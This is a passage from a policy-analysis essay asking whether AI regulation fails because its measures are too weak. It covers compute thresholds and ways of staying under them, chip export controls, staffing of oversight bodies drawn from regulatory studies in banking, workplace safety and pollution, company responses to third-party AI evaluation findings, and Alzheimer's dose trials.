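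The opposite error, missing a real effect, is at least as likely. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI published a single governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. The European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice. If a company also applies such a framework to its smaller models, testing will be equally thorough above and below the threshold, and the comparison will show no effect even if the law caused all of the improvement.

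Even a good discontinuity study would answer only part of the question about dose. It would estimate the effect of the present duties on models close to the compute threshold, which is useful to a government considering lowering the threshold slightly. It couldn't predict what audits would add to a law that now requires only reports.

### A fixed line covers more models every year

A law with a fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, even if governments leave it unchanged, because developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have crossed such thresholds by the end of 2028. They assume that the compute used for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year, a compromise between estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assign 30 to 40 per cent of that compute to training models for release, then divide this share among larger and smaller models in the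 proportions developers used from 2017 to 2023.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 20 | none known |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90 per cent range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

If the number of models above each threshold grew at a steady rate from April 2025 to the forecast's 2028 medians, about 60 models would be above 10^25 and ten above 10^26 today. The available counts are too vague for a strict check. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful", when steady growth would have given about seven. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Both statements fit the forecast, but "only a handful" would also fit a forecast half as high.

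On the median forecast, the EU's compute threshold will cover more than five times as many models at the end of 2028 as in April 2025, and the American threshold about 40 times as many. Not all of the developers will have legal duties, since some sell only in China, for example. If incidents fall over those years, that will be weak evidence that covering more models helped. Coverage will have grown because companies were building more powerful models, which also changes the number of incidents to expect without the law.

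The same threshold also becomes more lenient as algorithms improve. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations in 2024 will take about 1.6 × 10^23 in 2028, far below either threshold. So by 2028 the EU's threshold may cover too many harmless models and still miss dangerous ones.

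Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The European Commission can change its own threshold without a new law. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that the Commission was about to present member states with a plan for an update, but Bertuzzi found in April 2026 that it had not committed to one. If the Commission raises the threshold, the law will cover fewer models than it otherwise would, though perhaps still more than when it passed. Critics who then say the Commission has weakened the law would need to specify which of these numbers they are comparing with.

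### Getting the same model with less training

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways a developer can stay under a compute threshold without giving up much capability. Training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, or otherwise reusing the existing model, can take up to ten times less compute. Enlarging an existing model instead of starting from scratch takes 20 to 76 per cent less. If a developer lets a model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer, training it can take about 100 times less.

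Suppose a model would take 5 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch. By reusing an older model, the developer might get the same capability for 5 × 10^25, which is half the American threshold but still above the European one. By having the model do more computation each time it answers, the developer might train with only 5 × 10^24, which is below both. Each answer would then cost hundreds of times more. That would be too expensive for a product with millions of users, but people who want only a few answers to very hard questions could afford it, including many of the people these laws are meant to guard against.

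The Illinois text closes one gap by counting the compute for fine-tuning and other later changes as well as for the original training run. Its definition does not mention the compute for running the model.

These techniques also keep the bunching test from detecting avoidance. A developer who uses them to cut compute by nine tenths ends up far below the threshold, where no researcher would look for an excess of models. Most developers use the techniques just to save money, so a growing number of efficient models isn't evidence that anyone is avoiding the law.

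### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

Chip export controls restrict compute before anyone trains a model. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, their stated aim is to protect US national security by limiting adversaries' access to the computing power behind military and cyber uses of AI. The controls have produced the clearest dispute in AI policy about whether a measure failed or was too small, although they are not meant to make AI systems behave safely.

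In October 2022 the US government banned the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. The ban covered Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so were legal to sell. The government banned those in October 2023. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models.

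A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. The company had reported spending only $5.6 million to train an earlier model, V3. That figure covered 2.788 million H800 hours at $2 an hour for the final training run, but not the cost of buying the chips or running earlier experiments.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI development, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them efficiently. If that is right, stricter controls would be worse than looser ones. RAND replied that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the controls and that the government should close them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* largely agreed, and attributed much of DeepSeek's success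 to the flawed 2022 rules.

The record supports RAND and CSIS about the first year. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing tiny fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their connections to other chips but not their processing. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood by December 2022 that the policy would not work as intended, but it did not change the rules until October 2023. The 2024 memory rules had a similar problem, because reports of the plan appeared five months before the ban and gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

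### How much of the restriction reached China

The export controls set legal restrictions, but nobody has measured how much computing power Chinese companies lost as a result. Several reports show large gaps between the restrictions on paper and their effect in practice.

| Source of chips | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales to China, October 2022 to October 2023 | over $9 billion |
| Legal imports of downgraded Nvidia chips, 2024 | about 1 million chips |
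| Chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through a shell company working with Huawei, until 2024 | over 2 million chips |
| Eight smuggling networks, by mid-2024 | over $100 million each |
| Huawei's expected output, 2025 | 200,000 chips |

The dollar figures come from CSIS, and the first includes some chips that few people use for AI. The chip counts are rough and come from AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). RAND put the TSMC total at hundreds of thousands or more, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* counts hundreds of thousands of the main downgraded chip, the H20, by early 2025. Even so, the shell company alone seems to have obtained more chips than Huawei could legally make in several years.

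A count of chips can also mislead, because the reduced performance of each chip was part of the restriction. RAND calculates that an H20 has 6.7 times less computing performance than an H100. If the million legal imports were all H20s, they could do about as much training as 150,000 H100s. The H20 is much closer to the H100 for running a finished model, because its memory is fast. The downgrade therefore restricted training severely but deployment only mildly.

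Sources disagree about how the H800 compares with the H100. RAND considers their performance equal, which would mean that the 2022 rules achieved almost nothing. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and CSIS interprets this as the effect of using the H800.

Outsiders can't establish how much export controls limited even one company's access to chips. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* found that this was feasible, but that it is hard to tell from a model which chips trained it. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. If that estimate is right, the banned H100s were a fifth of these chips but, based on RAND's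 performance figures, provided about two fifths of their computing power.

Tighter rules also increased smuggling. CSIS reports that there was almost no demand for smuggled chips while the A800 and H800 were legal, because those chips were good enough. Large smuggling operations were running by early 2024, a few months after the ban. Each tightening of the rules can therefore reduce actual access to chips by less than it reduces legal access. Supporters of still tighter rules should subtract the extra smuggling from the benefit they expect.

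### What each side predicted

In 2022 American officials expected Chinese companies to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that complied with the controls. CSIS learned this from later interviews, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded at the time. It still supports the claim that the controls achieved much less than their designers had planned, but it does not show how far behind Chinese AI would have fallen if the plan had worked.

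Both sides' forecasts in early 2025 were too vague to settle much. RAND wrote that export controls "need time to take effect", and CSIS expected their main effect to come as AI companies increased their computing power tenfold, a hundredfold and more. Neither said how large the gap between American and Chinese models should become, or when. Brookings predicted that China would inevitably make its own leading-edge chips, but gave no date. As with the 2009 stimulus, an early warning is more useful if it includes a number. A defender of the controls could have predicted, for example, that the best Chinese model would trail the best American one by at least a year at the end of 2026.

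Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made the most specific prediction when he told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his network of companies was aiming for more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Huawei has obvious reasons to sound confident, but this claim can be tested.

### Chipmaking, model quality and deployment

The controls seem to have worked best on chipmaking. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the first sale to China, which was due in 2019. AI Frontiers argues that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would otherwise have bought many more of these machines and become second only to TSMC in advanced chips. This is speculative, but other evidence supports it. RAND notes that Huawei's 2022 AI chip had only 1.2 times the performance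 of its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

Much of this is probably because a 165-ton machine from a single supplier is hard to smuggle, while anyone can resell a server. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also describes equipment restrictions as more workable than chip restrictions. The success of equipment restrictions is therefore weak evidence that more chip restrictions would help.

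AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese developers, whose models scored close to American ones on standard tests. But those scores don't measure how good the Chinese models would have been with more chips. CSIS considers it possible that China would have been ahead. Researchers can't settle this with a synthetic control, because no combination of other countries resembles China. CSIS also found strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, part of its success came from American computing power, through a route that stricter chip limits would not have closed.

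The evidence on whether the controls limited deployment is mixed. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users after R1 became popular, probably because it lacked chips. Yet AI Frontiers also cites reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres. Some companies can lack chips while others leave theirs unused, but a shortage caused by poor management is not an effect of the controls.

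A comparison of the two countries can also overstate how much the controls slowed China. Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so most of those it did not sell to China went to American companies, as CSIS points out. If 100,000 chips go to American buyers instead of Chinese ones, the gap between the countries widens by 200,000, but China has only 100,000 fewer chips than it would have had. The gap may still be what matters for national security.

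By 2026 China had become a little less dependent on American chips for running AI models, but it was still well behind in making chips. The newsletter Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* describes a Chinese model that runs entirely on domestic chips, though its developers may have trained it on Nvidia chips. It also reports that Nvidia's newest chips have about three times the processing power of Huawei's best.

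### The turn to open models

Chinese developers also adapted by building on open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* by counting GitHub forks, the copies developers make of a project to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per repository every seven or eight weeks.

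The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power, which is some evidence that the controls were a cause. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save compute. But Jin and colleagues rightly describe their result as an association. China had been promoting open-source software since at least 2015, and both governments supported open AI before the chip controls. ChatGPT also came out less than eight weeks after the first controls, and Chinese developers had no official access to it, so they had a reason to turn to open models even without the chip controls.

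Forks also measure activity, not the quality of the resulting models. To show that the controls backfired, critics would need evidence that Chinese developers gained more from adapting than they lost from having fewer chips. RAND reasonably argues that if scarcity were such an advantage, start-ups with little computing power would lead the industry. CSIS adds that American companies were also working hard on efficiency and can copy what DeepSeek published. Neither argument rules out that adaptation offsets part of the effect of each new restriction. If it does, an estimate of a control's effect in its first year will be too high for its fifth year.

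### Looser rules and better enforcement

The government has since loosened the controls. In May 2025 it repealed a rule, issued that January, that was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. In December 2025 President Trump announced that it would license sales of the H200 to China, a more powerful chip than any it had allowed since 2022. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision, arguing that strict controls cost American companies their largest foreign market and may not work. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

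The decision makes the earlier predictions harder to test. If Chinese models catch up, critics can say that the controls never worked, and supporters can say that the government abandoned them just before they would have worked. But it also creates a new test. If a shortage of chips was holding Chinese companies back, those that receive H200s should soon train larger models or serve more users than similar companies that do not. The strongest companies will probably get the most chips, so researchers would have to adjust for that.

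Congress may strengthen enforcement of the chip export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export-control bills in April, and that the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop illegal shipments, was also moving through Congress. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Sanders, who supports the controls, says the United States could make smuggling negligible by requiring chips to verify their location. That would enforce the existing rules without banning anything new, so it would test the claim that smuggling undermined the controls. If smuggling nearly stopped and Chinese companies still trained and deployed models as fast as before, supporters could no longer attribute that pace to smuggling.

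## Oversight staffing

Thresholds and export controls need people to enforce them, and when enforcement falls short, regulators usually ask for more staff. They tend to send their staff to the riskiest firms, but researchers have found cases in banking, workplace safety and pollution control where something other than risk determined how much oversight a firm received. Some of these cases show only that oversight is better than none, while the insufficient-dose defence requires evidence that more oversight is better than less.

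### The office that moved to Dallas

Until 1983 an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised almost 500 savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five states. Thrifts take deposits and traditionally lend to home buyers. That September the office moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Most of the others were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents divided the territory, with about 250 thrifts each. Later in the decade, regulators considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum.

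The move had nothing to do with how risky the thrifts were, and federally chartered thrifts followed the same rules everywhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare those in the district with those in the rest of the country. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the move. Afterwards, the unsupervised thrifts put more of their assets into risky property investments. The difference averaged 3.5 to 5 percentage points and exceeded 7 by the end of 1985. These thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster and used accounting devices to overstate their capital. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, more roughly, that the lack of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

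This is strong evidence that some supervision is better than almost none, but much weaker evidence that adding supervisors helps an office that already has enough to visit everyone. The nearest thing to a test of more supervision came in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number, and the extra risk stopped growing. But supervision had started from a very low level, and oil prices collapsed in the same months, which probably discouraged property lending in Texas anyway.

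The thrift system also divided oversight into two jobs. Examiners from the federal board in Washington read a thrift's books and reported what they found, but they had no authority to ask for corrections. Supervisors decided what to do about the reports, and the staff who left were mainly supervisors. Examinations also fell by 28 per cent, and many took part of a day instead of several days, so the data can't fully separate the effect of fewer findings from the effect of fewer people who could act on them. Still, the district lost a much larger share of its supervisors than of its examinations. Most outside evaluators of AI models, like the examiners, can report problems but have no authority to ask for corrections.

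### Large banks in small districts

The US Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district's staff give special attention to its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the largest in New York had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would therefore rank near the top in St Louis but far down in New York.

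Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used this accident of geography by matching each bank among the top five or so in its district with two banks of similar size, complexity and business that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks received roughly twice as many hours of supervision. From 1991 to 2014, their earnings were about 40 per cent less volatile and their share of problem loans was about 25 per cent lower, though the evidence for the difference in problem loans is weaker. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

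Every bank in this comparison had a supervisor, so the study tests more oversight against less. It is the best evidence here for a director who wants a larger team. But it leaves out the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembled them. Being the biggest bank in a region might also make managers cautious for reasons unrelated to supervision, and Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences. Because they compare only two levels of attention, they also can't tell whether further increases would help as much as this one.

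The benefit appeared mainly around the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2008. In calm years the two groups looked much alike. Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) therefore recommend judging supervision over a full economic cycle. An AI institute could likewise look useless for several quiet years and then prevent a disaster. Its defenders should say beforehand what would count as a bad year for AI, such as a sharp rise in attempted cyberattacks using leading models, and how much better they expect closely watched companies to do in such a year.

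### One workplace inspection

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that inspectors had not visited. Levine told a congressional committee that the inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). The improvement lasted at least five years.

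The study counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so a study based on the logs might have concluded that inspections cause injuries. In the 1980s, reported injuries at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled when the federal regulator fined a few large plants for poor records.

The finding of no job loss is also more informative than many null results, because the 95 per cent interval for employment, from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent, rules out large losses. The interval for sales is wider, from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, and rules out much less.

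This was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't know the full list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. A review by the Department of Labor notes this limitation and rates the evidence for a causal effect as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error unlikely.

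The comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study compares one visit with no recent visit and doesn't show what a second would add. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from many studies and found that inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury (interval 3 to 43 per cent). It also cites evidence that the first visit improves compliance more than later visits do. If that is typical, inspecting firms that have never had a visit will do more good than returning to the others.

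### Twice as many pollution inspections

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the most direct test of extra inspections, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator and a team of economists randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections, about three a year on average. The other 479 continued as before. The regulator could normally choose which plants to visit, but the extra visits were scheduled at random.

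Plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator did not impose costly penalties on them any more often, and their average pollution did not fall significantly, according to the 2014 version of Duflo and colleagues' paper. An evaluator who counted only inspections and citations would have judged the programme a great success.

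*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) argues that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, whereas a supporter of inspections might say that even twice as many were too few. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it suspected most ten times. It saved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and the random extra visits found few of them. In the paper's simulations, an inspection assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

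More inspections could have worked in Gujarat if inspectors had been free to choose where to go. That conclusion depends on a model, whereas the weak effect of random inspections was measured in the experiment. It is still a reason to be wary of rules that give every AI model the same number of testing hours. Evaluators may do better with fewer hours if they can spend them on the AI models that worry them.

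### Staff without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is the main example of a government building up AI oversight by hiring. It reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. In an August 2026 job advertisement, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

Headcount and budget show how much oversight was announced, but the amount delivered depends on which models the staff can test, for how long, and with what access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But they note that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. If a leading company stopped cooperating, AISI could keep all its staff and still lose much of its ability to test that company's models before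 release, and hiring more people would not restore it.

Evaluators may soon have stronger legal backing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). However, a law could require a model to be audited without requiring anyone to fix the problems the auditor finds.

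### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety teams can also receive fewer resources than their employers promise. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

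Even the amount of computing OpenAI promised the team was less clear than it sounded. The pledge was for a fifth of the computing the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or 5 a year if the company spread them evenly. If the company then used 100 units in the first year and 300 in the second, the team's share would fall from 5 per cent to less than 2 per cent, and the company could still say it was keeping its promise. Readers who took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI used would have expected the team to get 20 units in the first year and 60 in the second.

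OpenAI has not published how much computing the team received, so outsiders can't tell whether the shortfall was small or nearly total. The team's short life therefore isn't evidence for or against the view that large amounts of computing help safety research, since nobody saw what the full amount would have achieved. A company that pledges computing to a safety team could avoid this problem by stating the amount in chip-hours per quarter and publishing how much the team used.

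### What companies do with the findings

Evaluators can reduce harm only if someone acts on what they find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, tries to measure how often that happens. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

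Most of these findings did not call for a response from anyone in particular. Casper and his colleagues classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

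| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | 100% |
| With a qualifying company response | 25 | 14% |
| Without one | 154 | 86% |

Governments did little more. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 serious findings (86 per cent) that have no documented response. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, since a public description could help attackers or lawyers. It may announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. When evaluators test a model before release, the company may fix the flaw before the report comes out. The next model may also lack the flaw for unrelated reasons. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. The study is compatible with both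 that figure and one close to 14 per cent.

There are some reasons to favour the lower end. Companies like to publicise their safety work, and a fix prompted by an outside evaluator would make good publicity. Even when a company documents its response, the new safeguard may not work. On the other hand, the study covers only published reports, and evaluators may settle many problems with companies in private.

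The researchers claim only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited. A better measure would be to repeat each test on the company's current model. If an attack that worked in March still works in September, the company's written responses in between hardly matter. If the attack now fails, users are safer from it, though the evaluators still have to find out why it failed.

### The bottleneck

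The contribution of an evaluation team can be written as a chain:

effect = findings × share acted on × harm avoided per fix

Suppose an institute produces 100 serious findings a year, companies act on 14 per cent of them, and each fix prevents half an incident on average. The 14 per cent is borrowed from the Belfer Center study as a pessimistic case, and the other numbers are invented. The table compares some ways to prevent more incidents.

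| | Findings | Share acted on | Incidents avoided per fix | Incidents avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff and powers | 100 | 14% | 0.5 | 7 |
| Twice the evaluators, same share | 200 | 14% | 0.5 | 14 |
| Twice the evaluators, same number of fixes | 200 | 7% | 0.5 | 7 |
| Present staff, power to require fixes | 100 | 70% | 0.5 | 35 |

People who say there was too little authority usually have the last row in mind. If companies act on only 14 per cent of findings, the institute would need five times as many evaluators to prevent as many incidents as it could by getting companies to act on 70 per cent. Doubling the staff would prevent only seven more incidents, and probably fewer, because a team twice the size usually finds less than twice as many flaws.

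But extra evaluators can still help when the share is low. In the second row, doubling the findings doubles the effect, whatever the share. Extra evaluators lead to no additional fixes only in the third row, where companies fix 14 flaws a year however many they hear about, perhaps because they assign a fixed number of engineers. Even then, a longer list might help companies choose more serious flaws to fix. The strength of the bottleneck argument therefore depends on whether fixes increase with findings. The Belfer study's reports span more than three years, so researchers could check whether documented responses grew as findings did.

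The last row's figure may also be too high. If companies already fix the most dangerous flaws, the remaining ones matter less. Suppose the first 14 fixes prevent half an incident each and the next 56 prevent only a tenth each. The power to require fixes would then raise the number of incidents prevented from 7 to 12.6, not to 35. If companies instead fix whatever is cheapest, the flaws they leave could be the worst ones, and requiring fixes could prevent more than 35 incidents. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which is true, so evaluators should record how serious each flaw is before they know whether the company will fix it.

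### Staff who follow up

The chain treats the share acted on as independent of staffing. Supporters of larger teams can reply that a bigger institute would have people to press companies for repairs, check the repairs and complain when nothing happens. Federal Reserve supervisors do similar work. When they find a problem at a bank, they usually set a timetable, approve the bank's plan for fixing it and track its progress. If the bank fails to comply, they can move from a confidential warning to a public order, growth restrictions or a fine. Some of the extra hours at top-ranked banks may well have gone into this work, though Hirtle and colleagues could not observe which activities reduced risk.

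An institute could try this without hiring anyone. If a fifth of its evaluators switched from testing to pressing companies to fix problems, it might produce 80 findings a year instead of 100. Companies would then have to act on more than 17.5 per cent of them to exceed the previous 14 fixes (80 × 0.175 = 14). That is a modest target, and failing to reach it would show the institute that persistence alone doesn't get companies to act.

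Follow-up appears to work best when the people doing it have legal powers. The staff who arrived in Dallas in 1986 could start enforcement proceedings, and enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent from the previous year. Gujarat's regulator could close plants or cut off their utilities, yet extra inspections did not lead to more of these heavy penalties, so legal powers are not enough if officials reserve them for extreme cases. A company can decline to answer AISI's staff, however long they persist.

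Publicity is another way to raise the share without many more staff. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about firms with violations, using a cut-off to decide which cases to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off and found that other workplaces improved after a release. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 more inspections. A regulator that responded to little improvement by asking for more inspectors would have overlooked a much cheaper measure.

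AI evaluators can't count on an effect of that size. The 449 reports were already public, and few of the serious findings led to a documented response. The press releases also named firms that had broken the law, and Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied because they feared how their workers would react. Most AI evaluations don't allege that anyone broke a law, and users may never hear of them. A short public list of unrepaired flaws, with the date the company learned of each one, would be closer to the safety regulator's press releases than a long technical report is.

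Researchers could test the authority argument by repeating the Belfer study's count in 2028. The study stops in August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of the largest general-purpose models. If a lack of authority was the problem, companies should by 2028 be acting on a much larger share of findings about models covered by the EU's law. Researchers will have to retest the models as well as count announcements, because a legal duty to report could lead companies to file more paperwork without making more repairs.

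### Whether training adds people

An institute can double its number of evaluators without increasing the total amount of safety work. When a government hires a safety researcher from a company, the government gains capacity that the company loses. AISI emphasises that its staff came from leading companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and that several of its leaders worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Such hiring may still be worthwhile, because an outsider is freer to publish bad news.

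Training programmes are supposed to increase the number of AI safety researchers. They typically report how many graduates now work on AI safety, and some ask graduates whether they would have entered the field anyway. There seems to be no published comparison with similar people who did not take part. Programmes select applicants who are already talented and interested, and many would have found a safety job without help. If 80 per cent of a programme's graduates take safety jobs, but 75 per cent of all its graduates would have done so anyway, the programme has added few researchers.

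The programmes could investigate this with records they already have. Most score their applicants and turn many away. People who just missed a place should resemble those who just got one, so the difference in their later careers gives a reasonable estimate of what the programme added. One programme would probably be too small to give a clear answer. If 21 of the 30 people just above the cutoff worked in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 15 of the 30 just below it, the difference would be 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about −4 to 44 points. Five similar programmes with the same results could pool their data and narrow the interval to roughly 9 to 31 points.

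Even a clear result would leave open whether the programme increased the amount of work done. If a graduate takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, the programme has changed only who does the work. To find out whether this happened, somebody would have to ask employers how strong their second choice was and whether they would otherwise have left the post empty.

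## Trials that raise the dose and tests agreed in advance

Doctors sometimes argue that a treatment failed because patients got too little of it, and researchers occasionally run another trial at a higher dose to test this. Three such disputes, over two Alzheimer's drugs and a treatment for winter depression, ended very differently.

### Solanezumab at four times the dose

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that forms clumps, called plaques, in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Eli Lilly's antibody solanezumab binds to single molecules of amyloid before they clump. Two trials, EXPEDITION 1 and 2, each compared 400 mg every four weeks with a placebo in about 1,000 patients with mild or moderate dementia. Overall, the drug worked no better than the placebo, but in EXPEDITION 1 patients with mild dementia scored better on cognitive tests if they took it. *A Critique of the Drug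 Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* reports that the researchers therefore made the scores of patients with mild dementia the main outcome of EXPEDITION 2 before that trial ended, but the drug failed on that outcome too.

EXPEDITION 3 enrolled 2,129 people with mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. According to *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, their scores worsened by 6.65 points on solanezumab and 7.44 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drug reached its target, cutting free soluble amyloid by 90 per cent. The result looked like a failure of the theory, but the small difference in the drug's favour meant that the 400 mg dose might have been too low.

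Researchers running a fourth trial, A4, acted on that view. Sperling, Donohue and colleagues (2023), in *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer’s Disease*, report giving the drug or a placebo to 1,169 people who had raised amyloid but no symptoms yet. In 2017 they raised the dose from 400 mg to 1,600 mg and extended the trial to 240 weeks so that participants would spend long enough on the higher dose. They had also named the effect they were looking for, a benefit of 0.53 to 0.57 points on a combined cognitive score, which they expected to mean about 30 per cent slower decline. The trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

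The solanezumab group declined by 1.43 points and the placebo group by 1.13. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.82 points worse on the drug to 0.22 points better, so it excluded the benefit the researchers hoped for. It also excluded a 30 per cent reduction in the placebo group's decline, which would have been only 0.34 points because that group declined so little. Brain scans showed that amyloid grew by 11.6 units on the drug and 19.3 on placebo, so a lack of biological effect can't explain the null result.

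A determined defender of the drug could still object that A4 changed the stage of the disease as well as the dose, and that nobody compared 1,600 mg directly with 400 mg. About 970 people had enrolled before the increase, and almost 30 per cent of participants missed the final test. Sperling and colleagues also raise the possibility that the higher dose removed so much single-molecule amyloid that it harmed cognition, which would make the dose-response curve an inverted U. Eli Lilly did not pursue any of these arguments. NeurologyLive quotes John Sims, a senior medical executive at the company, who said that the trial ended the drug's clinical development and that targeting soluble amyloid in this way "is not effective in this population".

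The theory that amyloid drives the disease survived, with a new measure of dose, the amount of plaque removed. Sperling and colleagues point to trials of other drugs, where drugs that removed most of the plaque slowed patients' decline and drugs that removed less had disappointing results. These trials support the new claim about dose, but they are no reason to try more solanezumab, which doesn't bind to plaque.

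### Aducanumab and the patients who got the full dose

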